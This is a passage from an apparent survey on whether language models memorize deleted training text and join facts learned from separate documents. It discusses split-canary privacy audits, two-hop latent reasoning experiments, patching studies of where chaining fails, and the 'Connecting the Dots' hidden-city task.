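As the filters became stricter, the surviving sequences shifted from quotations and templates to patterns. Liu and colleagues searched the data for near copies of a few sequences that had survived the weaker filters, and found some for each one. They found no case of what they call creative generalization. A numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office, which survived the 5-token filter, may be an exception. The model may have assembled it from dates in differently worded documents, which would be closer to combining facts. But the search did not cover this list, so its origin is unknown.

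Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-copy version as one of the ten experiments in their pretraining run. They selected 1,000 sequences that an existing OLMo 2 model had memorized, replaced every training sequence that contained one of them, and checked that none of their other experiments had put the text back. Their new model completed 74.4% of the removed sequences. This figure may be higher because their corpus was larger, 210 billion tokens instead of 33.6 billion, and so likely to contain more near copies of any common text.

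The 40% and 74.4% figures come from experiments that started with text a model had already memorized, and such text tends to be repetitive. They therefore don't measure the chance that a model will reproduce an arbitrary deleted document. Many of the sequences that Bordt and Pawelczyk found were software licenses and other boilerplate. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) similarly reports that most of the sequences that models of every size had memorized were either unusual, such as code snippets, or heavily duplicated, such as licenses. A model should be much less likely to reproduce a deleted private email that had no near copies.

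A random secret removes some of this ambiguity, because no template or counting pattern leads to 4831. But if a model produces the code, the auditor still has to find out whether it connected the code to Mara.

### Scattered gaps and separate pieces

Liu and colleagues also tried to make models complete texts that they had never seen intact. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a news excerpt about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, on these versions.

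Replacing random tokens barely protected the text. Even when each token had a 50% chance of being replaced, the smallest model learned to complete the original word for word. This makes sense because the damage was in different places each time. Any two neighboring tokens were both intact in about a quarter of the versions, while the random tokens never formed a consistent alternative. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case, which changes how the text divides into tokens, was also generally ineffective.

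Cutting the text into overlapping pieces was much more effective. Each training example contained one piece, with random tokens in place of the rest. With 25-token pieces, the models mostly failed to complete the text, and with 100-token pieces only some succeeded. Making the pieces overlap more had little effect. One reason may be that random tokens followed each piece, so the models kept learning that anything could come next.

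A model may therefore learn two overlapping excerpts without being able to recite the whole text. Models are much better at repairing many damaged copies of a whole text than at joining pieces that appeared only separately in training. However, the pieces in this experiment were surrounded by random tokens, and excerpts in ordinary prose might be easier to join.

### A high score without inference

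A split canary can score well even if the model never joins its two halves. In the locker example, suppose the auditor tests the model with "Mara Venn's locker code is ____". This shares "locker" and "code is" with the training sentence "The blue locker's code is 4831". Those shared words alone may make 4831 more probable, no matter whom the test sentence names.

The effect could be large. Suppose an auditor plants 50 split canaries in this format, each with its own person, locker and code. The model learns that these 50 codes tend to follow "locker" and "code is", but doesn't link any of them to a person. When the auditor asks about Mara, the model ranks the 50 planted codes above the other 9,950, and her code could be anywhere among the top 50. At rank 25, its exposure is log₂(10,000 / 25), or about 8.6 bits. An unseen code would score that high in only one of 400 draws. The score would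 show that the model had retained the code, but not that it had worked out whose code it was.

A membership test on the sentence "Mara Venn's locker code is 4831" could give a misleading result even more easily. The model's loss on the sentence could fall because it had learned Mara's name from one document and the code from the other, just as separate pieces of a passage raised its membership score. Exposure avoids only part of this problem, because it cancels out the familiarity of Mara's name but not that of the code.

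Removing duplicates would not help. The two locker sentences are far shorter than 50 tokens and are not copies of each other, so a standard filter would leave both in place. A filter strict enough to catch the overlap with the test sentence would remove the canary, because it would delete the only document that contains the code. If each digit is one token, "code is 4831" is a shared run of six tokens, so a 5-token filter would delete that document.

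The auditor can instead reduce the overlap by wording the test question differently from the documents, for example by asking which digits open the place where Mara keeps her things. This removes the most obvious cue, although "digits" and "open" may still suggest any code the model has learned. A model that has combined the documents should favor 4831 for Mara and a different code for the owner of the red locker, and familiar wording alone can't explain that difference.

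## Chaining two facts learned from separate documents

In a two-hop question, such as the one about Mara Venn's locker, one document links A to B, another links B to C, and the tester names A and asks for C. Most experiments require the model to answer directly, because a model that can first write down B, the bridge entity, only has to answer two easy questions.

With real facts, a correct answer is hard to interpret because A and C may have appeared together in the training data. For example, many web pages mention both the song "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model could name her as the spouse of the song's performer without first identifying the performer as John Lennon.

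### Filtering out shortcuts

Researchers who use real facts try to remove questions with such shortcuts. They can search a large public collection of web text for documents that mention both A and C, and drop the question if they find any. The search becomes less reliable the more the public text differs from the model's training data, which most developers keep secret. It also misses documents that use another name for A or C.

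A model can also guess the answer from part of the question. If asked for the spouse of a song's performer, it might answer "Yoko Ono" whatever the song, because she is one of the best-known spouses of a performer. To check for this, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, removed A (here, the song) or the first relation (here, "performer") from each question and excluded the questions a model still answered correctly. They also scored each model only on questions for which it could recall both facts separately, so a missing fact couldn't explain a failure.

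They tested 19 models this way, on samples of 1,500 questions from a set of more than 71,000. The models did worse when they answered directly than when they wrote out a chain of thought, and many got no direct answers right in most question categories.

Even with these filters, Balesni and colleagues don't count the correct direct answers as firm evidence of reasoning. Nobody can reliably filter a whole pretraining corpus, and earlier work they cite traced much, though not all, of the success on such questions to answers already in the corpus.

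### Invented couples and their birth cities

Invented facts avoid the problem. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing.

For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, once with a direct answer and once with a chain of thought, to give the model practice in answering two-hop questions. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two single facts, always in separate examples. Each question and answer came in 30 wordings, for a total of 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

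The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data. They then asked two-hop questions about the 243 held-out chains. All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well with a chain of thought, although GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer directly, all four scored at chance.

The test setup gave the models a fair amount of help. Each prompt included 20 worked examples, and for the two open models the researchers restricted outputs to the possible answers. The models had also been trained on 450 chains of exactly the same form.

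Accuracy alone could miss a weak effect, since training might make "Showing" more probable for Russ without making it the top answer. The researchers therefore compared the open models' loss on the correct cities with their loss on the same cities shuffled among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so on average the models gave the right city no more probability than a city from someone else's chain. An exposure test would probably have found no effect either.

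The success with a chain of thought matters for privacy because a model that doesn't reveal a secret when asked directly may reveal it when a user lets it write out its steps.

However, the model's success on two-hop questions with a chain of thought depended partly on practice examples that joined two facts. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on single facts alone, it recalled them about as well as before but did much worse on these questions. Its accuracy without a chain of thought stayed at chance under every mixture of training data. A split canary would normally add only its two halves to the training data, without examples of joining them, so a similar model would probably show the weaker result in an audit.

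Balesni and colleagues also tried controlling which layers stored each fact and rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity. Neither improved direct answers.

### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama 3 8B answered some of the held-out two-hop questions directly once both facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues always put the marriage before the spouse's birthplace and kept everything else the same. The order may matter because of the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A".

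The researchers then separated the two facts with other text. Accuracy held up when the extra sentences concerned the same couple, such as their heights and shared love of climbing. It fell when the document also contained facts about three other couples, and dropped to chance with ten other couples. Even then, the model's loss was lower on the correct city than on a random one.

This success may not involve chaining. Russ's name is already in the context when the model learns to predict "Showing", so training can link Russ to Showing without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues also suggest this. The version with three other couples is hard to interpret too, because a model that had only learned which four cities appeared in Russ's document could pick the right one a quarter of the time. Comparing the right city with the other three would help show whether the model had learned more than that.

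The halves of a split canary therefore have to be in separate training sequences, which the Hubble models' rule of one planted document per sequence would ensure.

The task was also easier when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B, without any fine-tuning, the facts about 11 couples in random order, then asked a two-hop question about one of the couples. The model got some of these questions right when answering directly. It could therefore sometimes do the joining step when it didn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights.

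### One invented fact and one natural fact

The best evidence that models can chain separately learned facts in a direct answer comes from an experiment that combined invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked about a property of the real thing, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. The model knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but since Nadia is invented, no document could have linked her to him.

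The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, and 63 types of question. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly. If recall had been the only obstacle, it would have answered about 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%, so it chained fewer than a third of the pairs it probably knew. Accuracy also varied a lot with the type of entity.

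This is still far above the result for fully invented chains, which was at chance level. In preliminary tests, differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing did not explain the contrast.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) ran a similar test on 18 sets from the same benchmark, with 1,380 two-hop questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17% of them correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 11%. Shi then added a training objective that made the model's internal representation of a phrase like "Nadia's favorite language" resemble its representation of the real name. Accuracy rose to 49% and 41%, so the low scores after ordinary fine-tuning were not a fixed limit of these models. When the question used the real name, leaving only one step, the models scored 67% and 66%.

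Another of Shi's experiments compares old and new facts within the same chains by using knowledge editing, in which researchers change a fact in a finished model. For example, they train the model to state that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then ask who is the head of state of the person's country. Before editing, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 51% to 54% of the test questions correctly. After fine-tuning changed a fact that led to the bridge, they answered about 30% correctly, although they could state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time.

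Some of this drop may occur because the model still uses the old fact. A planted secret about an invented person has no older version to compete with. But competition can't explain all the errors, because in a quarter to a half of them the models answered with the new bridge, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. A model that answered "the blue one" when an auditor asked for Mara's code would likewise have recalled the first fact without going on to the second.

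### Training text that joins two people

Karmim and colleagues' models answered only about 1% of two-step questions about people from separate biographies. The researchers also tested whether a different kind of pretraining text would help. Each invented person had six attributes, including a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy.

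The pretraining data included ordinary biographies of everyone. The exposed people also appeared in extra text that combined facts about two people, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. Only some of this text named the friend. It was written either in ordinary sentences or as the short subject-relation-value entries found in databases. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group.

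| Extra text about exposed people | Two-hop questions, exposed people | Single facts, held-out people | Two-hop questions, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Database entries that don't name the friend | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Both formats, with and without the name | 76% | 82% | 1% |

The models may have recalled many of the answers behind the 76% from single documents, so that figure isn't strong evidence that models can learn to chain facts. A sentence that gives the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend without naming the friend answers a two-hop question about Zinedine by itself. Two other results fit this explanation. The models stayed near 1% on three-hop questions even for exposed people, and text that named the friend did not help on its own, perhaps because the models learned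 from it to connect the birthday with the friend's name instead of with Zinedine.

Karmim and colleagues similarly conclude that the extra text created associations for particular people, not a general ability to combine facts. The held-out people are therefore the better test of cross-document integration, and two-hop accuracy for them stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine conditions.

Forgetting doesn't explain this failure, although the extra text did reduce recall of some single facts about the held-out people. A model with a Llama-style architecture, trained with the database entries, recalled 99% of the single facts about held-out people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions about them, compared with 77% for exposed people.

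An important limit of this result is that it comes only from small models. Karmim and colleagues argue that their finding concerns missing training text, which extra parameters can't supply, and two-hop accuracy was 1% at all three sizes they tried. But all three models were tiny by current standards. The smallest had 124 million parameters and the largest had 774 million, about a tenth as many as Llama 3 8B.

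For split canaries, this would mean that worked examples about other people don't help. An auditor could plant hundreds of sentences linking other people to their locker codes, and the model might still fail to link Mara to hers.

### Chains of well-known facts

Models do much better when both facts are natural. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared facts in the prompt with facts in the weights. The researchers used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 200 chains of each length from one to six steps. For example, finding the year the director of *Jaws* was born takes two steps. They dropped chains in which Wikidata directly linked two non-neighboring entities, or in which one entity's name contained the name of a later one. They tested each model only on chains for which it had learned every fact.

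In tests that supplied the facts in the prompt, the researchers gave every entity an invented name and mixed the facts with 16 similar chains, so the model couldn't rely on memory. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of open models, answered every two-step question correctly from the prompt, but only 37% to 64% from memory. At four steps, none scored above 12% from memory, while Kimi scored 81% from the prompt.

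The perfect score with invented names shows that unfamiliar names do not in themselves prevent chaining, so the trouble with Russ and Hay probably lies in how models store or retrieve such facts.

The scores from memory probably overstate chaining, because the filter removes links in Wikidata but the model learned from web pages. A page about *Jaws* may give Steven Spielberg's year of birth even though Wikidata has no direct link between the film and the year.

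Models can struggle to combine even facts in the prompt if the task is less direct. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The same three model families named a correct point 9% to 40% of the time, although they almost always named a direct neighbor correctly. The locker question has only one path, whereas this task requires the model to choose among many paths and exclude points it could reach in one step.

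Newer models are quickly getting better at chaining natural facts. Questions that combine unrelated topics, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, leave less room for shortcuts. On a set of such questions, answering without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of them right, and 34% of the three-step questions. Its prompts included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as meaningless filler, which gave it more room to compute before answering. Without the filler, it scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions.

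GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. One puzzle goes from Belgrade to its airport, then to the inventor the airport is named after, the number of letters in his surname, and the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra gave the right element directly in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30%. When the puzzle started several steps earlier, with Albert Einstein's birth city, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. These are only a few handmade puzzles, but they are good evidence that language models can chain facts from memory in a direct answer.

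### Why invented facts are harder to chain

Shortcuts explain part of the gap between invented and natural facts. A model that has already read the answer to a two-hop question doesn't need to chain anything, and this can happen only with natural facts. But shortcuts don't explain the whole gap, because a split canary can show integration in direct answers without them. The experiment with Nadia and Scala found such integration even though no document gave the answer about Nadia.

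Fine-tuning may also store facts in a less usable form than pretraining does. If so, a model should chain the halves of a split canary more easily when they are in its pretraining data, and an audit that only fine-tunes a finished model would underestimate the risk. Shi's editing experiment supports this, since ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the same chains and a different training objective raised it again. The biography experiment by Karmim and colleagues is evidence against it, because their models learned every biography in pretraining and still failed to chain the facts. However, those models were so small that they may have failed for another reason.

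Familiarity with the bridge entity fits more of the evidence. Scala appears in a huge number of documents, which discuss its creator, release date and the programs people write in it, while Hay appears in only two facts. A model may need to see an entity in many contexts during training before it can use that entity to link facts. Balesni and colleagues mention a related limitation of their data, that every bridge entity had exactly two single facts. They note that earlier work on small models found the balance between single facts and two-hop facts to be crucial.

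This would also modify Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that a person must appear in text that combines facts before a model can chain facts about that person. Nadia never appeared in such text, yet Llama 3 8B could sometimes chain through her favorite language. Perhaps only the bridge needs to appear in text that combines facts. The biographies don't test this possibility, because the friends of held-out people were also held out, so neither the person nor the bridge appeared in the combined text.

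If familiarity is what matters, the blue locker is a poor bridge because only two planted facts in the training data mention it. Auditors could test this by planting more documents that describe the locker's location, size and broken hinge, but never its owner or code. If the model then began to answer 4831 when asked for Mara's code, the extra documents would have made the bridge usable without revealing any of the secret.

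The same evidence also fits another explanation, that the second fact has to be one the model has known for a long time. In the mixed experiments, the natural fact always came second and supplied the answer. A random code can't be a long-known fact, because the auditor has only just drawn it. Even if Mara kept her things in a famous landmark instead of a locker, the fact linking the landmark to 4831 would be new to the model. The model could still chain the two facts if it only needs a familiar bridge, but it would fail if it needs an old second fact. The published results for Nadia and people like her don't show which explanation is right.

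An auditor could avoid this uncertainty by randomizing the first fact instead. For example, the auditor could draw Mara's favorite programming language from a list of 50 well-known ones with different creators, plant only that fact, and then ask who created her favorite language. The answer would still depend on a random draw, so the auditor would know the odds of guessing it. The maximum exposure would be log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. But the second fact would come from ordinary web text, which the auditor doesn't control.

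Model size may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. In Shi's editing experiment, moving from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning only from 30% to 38%. Recent models have made much larger gains on natural facts, but these may come from changes in design or training as well as from size. The strongest model in the experiment with Russ and Hay was GPT-4o, from 2024. If models get better at chaining planted facts as they get better at chaining natural ones, a split canary that shows no integration in a model of GPT-4o's generation could show it in GPT-6 Astra. Developers would then have to repeat the audit for each new model.

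## Why a model can know both facts and fail to join them

To answer a two-hop question directly, a model has to find the bridge entity partway through a single forward pass and use it before the pass ends. Several recent papers examined model internals to see where this fails. They agree that the facts are usually in the weights, but in a place or form the model can't use for chaining. They disagree about which of the two steps fails, and this affects what an auditor can conclude when a model never links Mara to 4831.

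### Two lookups in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates this state in a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component adds information stored in the layer's weights, such as facts about a person named in the text. Each layer runs once per pass, so a fact stored only in layer 6 can't be added to a state that has already reached layer 15.

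Suppose the prompt is "The code of Mara Venn's locker is". Early layers have to turn the hidden state at "Mara Venn's locker" into one that stands for the blue locker, and later layers have to use that state to look up the code. If the model identifies the blue locker at layer 20 but stores its code at layer 10, the second lookup fails. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "blue" as a new token, which goes through every layer from the bottom.

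Researchers test such explanations by patching. They replace the hidden state at one layer with a state from another layer or prompt, then check whether the answer changes.

### When the second fact is new

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented symbols. There were 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers, but the researchers built these questions from only 95% of the facts. The model never saw the other 5% used in a two-hop question. The table calls these facts unpracticed and gives accuracy on new two-hop questions:

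| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | 100% | 100% |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | over 80% | 97% |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | near 0% | 97% |
| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model learned to chain an unpracticed first fact late in training, but after 3.5 million training steps it still had not learned to chain an unpracticed second fact.

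Patching showed that by layer 5 the model had a hidden state for the bridge entity. Late in training, the researchers could replace that state with the one a different fact produced for the same entity without changing the answer. The failure occurred in the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output token. For a two-hop question, the upper layers must look up the second fact, and they had learned to do this only for facts that had come second in training questions. When the researchers blocked layers 6 to 8 from using information from the earlier token, accuracy on single facts barely changed, but two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero.

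The experiments on Nadia and Scala left open whether chaining needs a familiar bridge or a long-known second fact. In the symbolic data, every bridge had 20 facts of its own, nearly all of them practiced, but the model still failed when the second fact it needed was unpracticed, so a familiar bridge was not enough. If larger models behave the same way, planting extra documents about the blue locker's hinge and location would not make its code usable.

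*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports a stricter pattern, in which models could use a fact learned from single-fact questions in either position only if it had also appeared in that position in a two-hop question. The two papers differ only about the first fact, possibly because Zhang and colleagues trained for so long.

The proposed remedy is the looped model, a recurrent-style design in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The model in effect runs the same four layers twice, so a fact it learned for direct questions is available again for the second lookup. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, looped models answered 74% to 79% of the questions with an unpracticed second fact and 62% to 66% of those with two unpracticed facts. With symbolic data, they answered about 60% of the questions with two unpracticed facts,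 according to an appendix, so the gain depends on the setup.

The training data was also unusually favorable, with about seven two-hop questions for every practiced fact, compared with the ratio of about 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues cite for a widely used set of real questions. Still, the comparison shows that architecture alone can make two models trained on the same documents differ greatly in cross-document integration.

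### When the first fact is new

Shi's editing experiment covers the opposite case, where fine-tuning changes the first fact, such as a person's citizenship, and the model already knows the second.

Shi first located the layers where the second lookup uses the bridge. In an unedited model, Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of this person" with the model's hidden state for the country's name in "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the state somewhere in layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy on the second step from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the country. Replacing it in late layers didn't help. The model kept using the bridge until about layer 24.

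Fine-tuning had hardly changed the bridge in these layers. At layer 24, the phrase's hidden state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and 38% afterward. The model could output "Japan" when asked for the country, but internally the phrase usually still represented the old country. Shi concludes that fine-tuning writes a new fact near the output, as a word to output, while the second lookup needs an entity in the middle layers. Patching supports this, since replacing only the bridge's state raised two-hop accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% across several ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, so the second lookup still worked.

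The training objective that raised accuracy for people like Nadia, called LEGIBLE, puts this idea into practice. It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

h is the hidden state of the model being trained at the end of the bridge phrase, and e is the original model's hidden state when it reads the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where the second lookup finishes using the bridge. A second penalty keeps the model's representation of the same phrase unchanged for three other people. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

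With LEGIBLE, the three models in the editing experiment correctly answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the two-hop questions, compared with 51% to 54% with their original facts. CaKE, an earlier method that trains on practice questions written by another language model, reached 27% to 34%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

For each training method, Shi also measured the share of middle layers in which the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one. The correlation between this share and two-hop accuracy was 0.95 across 18 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.84 and 0.89 for the other two models, with 14 versions each. These figures probably overstate the support for the theory, because the versions include ones trained with LEGIBLE, which directly optimizes the bridge, at several strengths in Qwen's case. The results within methods that don't directly optimize the bridge are more convincing.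 Models trained with those methods correctly answered 36% to 45% of the questions in which the bridge mostly resembled the new entity, and 14% to 24% of the rest.

With LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B kept only 66% of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, though it kept even fewer, 42%, with ordinary fine-tuning. The method also needs a bridge that the original model already represents well, such as Japan or Scala, and the model has no such representation of a locker that an auditor has just invented.

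### Facts stored separately for different uses

Both explanations imply that a model can store a fact for one use and lack it for another. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found this for well-known facts from pretraining. They followed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through the public training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, testing each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model kept each fact in one shared place, a fact it could retrieve in one format should be available in every other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of 1,031 test cases, the fact did not appear in the other format when this theory predicted it would. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

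They then searched finished models for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. The formats included two-hop questions with the fact as either the first or second step. In one typical case, switching off such a set cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in its own format and by at most 8% in the others. A model can therefore lose the ability to use a fact as a second step and still state it when asked directly, which fits the results of Zhang and colleagues in much larger models. But the search was designed to find separable components, so it doesn't prove that a model holds a complete extra copy of the fact for each use.

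Chain of thought appears to draw on several of these stored versions. In tests on landmarks and their countries, switching off a format's own components cut the accuracy of direct answers by 20% to 72%, but cut accuracy with a chain of thought by only 12% to 30%. Switching off a different format's components hurt chain of thought more than direct answers. This may be another reason models can join some facts when they write out their reasoning but not when they answer directly.

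Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, show how far such separation can go. They gave every token in English web text up to eight different ID numbers, as if the same text came in eight unrelated languages. One small model needed five times as many training steps to reach the same loss with eight versions as with one. The slowdown disappeared when all versions of a word started from identical values, so the model was able to share what it learned across versions, but ordinary training didn't produce that sharing.

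When trained on examples that translated between the versions, the models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly but usually kept storing the versions separately. A model with about a billion parameters, trained on eight versions, began to merge them only when translations made up half of its training data.

In a more realistic test, Howe and Wingate trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. Models trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in biography form. When the training data also included the same facts as questions and answers, this fell to 18.8%, although the models answered nearly all the questions correctly. Howe and Wingate chose the number of people to fill the model's capacity, so the formats may not compete in the same way in a large model with spare capacity. But if one half of a split canary appeared only in chat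 logs and the other only in database tables, separate storage by format could be another reason the model fails to join them.

### Where the explanations conflict

Zhang and colleagues find that the bridge is sound but the second lookup fails, while Shi finds the reverse. Which fact was new explains most of this conflict. In Shi's main test, the second fact was old, and the model could already look it up from the middle layers. In the symbolic experiment, the failures occurred when the second fact was unpracticed. Both halves of the locker secret are new, so both problems could occur at once.

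Another of Shi's results seems to contradict this account, but it may have a different explanation. When the edited fact came last in the chain, the model answered correctly 81% to 89% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the second fact was new. Shi edited each case separately, so the model had only one or a few new answers to give, and it also stopped answering many questions about other subjects correctly. It may have given the newly trained answer to any similar question. An auditor who planted a single locker code could be misled in the same way.

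The papers also disagree about where fine-tuning puts a fact. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on pairs of biomedical or academic facts that they mostly did not know. The models memorized more than 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them. The researchers then copied the hidden state of the entity named in the question from one layer to another within the same model. Copies from both early and late layers helped, as long as they went into the middle. For the biomedical facts, the results were:

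| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | State copied from an unrelated fact | Own state moved to another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 13% | 15% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11% | 29% | 18% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 39% | 19% | 50% |

The last column is an upper limit because the researchers used the most effective layers. But an unrelated state helped far less, so most of the gain must come from information about the entity that was already in the model.

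Storage in early layers doesn't fit a simple version of Shi's claim that fine-tuning writes near the output. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) likewise found that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that this leads to different kinds of generalization. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two routes for recalling a fine-tuned fact, one at the tokens that name the entity and the other at the last token before the answer. If a model recalls a fact only at the last token, it could still answer a direct question, but the recall would probably come too late for the fact to serve as a bridge to another fact.

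Dai and colleagues also proposed a remedy that trains the entity's middle-layer state to resemble its later state. It nearly doubled chaining accuracy in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% in two Llama models. In Shi's tests, the same method scored 11% to 25%, below the 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. The two papers used different facts and different ways of training on them, which may explain the conflict, but it is still a reason for caution about any general remedy.

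### Fine-tuned facts and pretrained facts

The layer experiments suggest why a model might chain pretrained facts more easily than fine-tuned ones. An audit that finds no integration after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about pretraining. Dai and colleagues observed that once a model can recall a fact, the training loss is nearly zero, so further training does little to push the fact into the layers where chaining happens. In the symbolic experiment, chaining appeared long after the model had memorized its training questions, and fine-tuning runs are usually much shorter than that. Pretraining also mixes each fact with far more text, which favors storing it in a reusable form.

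Models can also sometimes join a fine-tuned fact to another fact. Feng and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer "Japanese" when asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. As in the Nadia example, the models had learned the second fact, that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, before fine-tuning.

The biography experiment by Karmim and colleagues showed that pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model can combine facts either. They leave open whether a model could learn to combine related facts from ordinary long documents in which they appear together. Shi also found that models fail to combine some pretrained facts for the same reason as fine-tuned ones. On questions where Qwen2.5-7B knew both facts, retraining the first fact with LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 75% to 89% without adding any new information.

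An auditor could test whether the training stage matters by planting matched split canaries in the pretraining data of one model and the fine-tuning data of another with the same architecture, then bringing both models to the same level of recall on the single facts. If only the model that saw the canaries in pretraining favored 4831 for Mara, a negative result from fine-tuning would be weak evidence that models can't join facts learned in pretraining.

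## Inferring a hidden value from many observations

A model that can't combine two planted facts may still infer a value that no training document states if thousands of documents each contain a small clue to it. The best-known evidence comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which introduced five tasks of this kind and reported results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the tasks to study how models combine such clues.

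### The hidden value and the test

The researchers call the ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. Each task has a hidden value z and two ways of generating text from it, φ_T for training and φ_E for evaluation:

training documents d₁, …, dₙ ∼ φ_T(z)

test questions Q ∼ φ_E(z)

If z is the identity of an unnamed city, φ_T might produce training documents that state the city's distance from other cities, and φ_E might produce questions about its food. The questions differ in form from the documents, and the prompt contains none of the documents. To answer the questions well, a model must have learned z and be able to apply what it knows from pretraining.

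The locker secret depends on both of its documents, because if either is removed, nothing connects Mara to 4831. No single document is essential for inferring a hidden value, so deleting one distance out of thousands would leave the city just as easy to identify. A differential privacy guarantee for single documents would therefore give almost no protection to a value inferred from thousands of them.

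### Five hidden cities

In the Locations task, the hidden cities are Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each has a code name with a random number, such as City 50337 for Paris. A training document gives either the distance or the compass direction between a hidden city and a known one. For example, one document puts City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney, so it lies somewhere on a ring around Sydney. A distance from Santiago gives a second ring, which crosses the first in at most two places, and further documents identify the correct one.

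The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so that no nearby city would reveal its location. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result, so that the model couldn't match it to a distance memorized in pretraining. For each hidden city, they combined 500 known cities, two kinds of question and five wordings to produce 5,000 documents. Another 45 documents compared the hidden city with itself or the other hidden cities, for a total of 5,045.

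Ten copies of GPT-3.5 were fine-tuned for one pass over the data, with new code names for each copy, so the link between a code name and its city was as arbitrary as a canary's secret. For known cities left out of training, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time.

The models could also use what they had inferred. In a multiple-choice question about a common food in City 50337, with four wrong options from nearby countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. Answering requires a further step from the city to its country's food. As with Nadia's favorite programming language, only the first fact, here the city's identity, was new to the models.

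The models were much worse at estimating distances under 2,000 km, which their training had not covered. They did poorly even on the distance between a hidden city and the real city it stood for, which is zero. A model could apparently name a city correctly but still be unable to use that information in some kinds of question.

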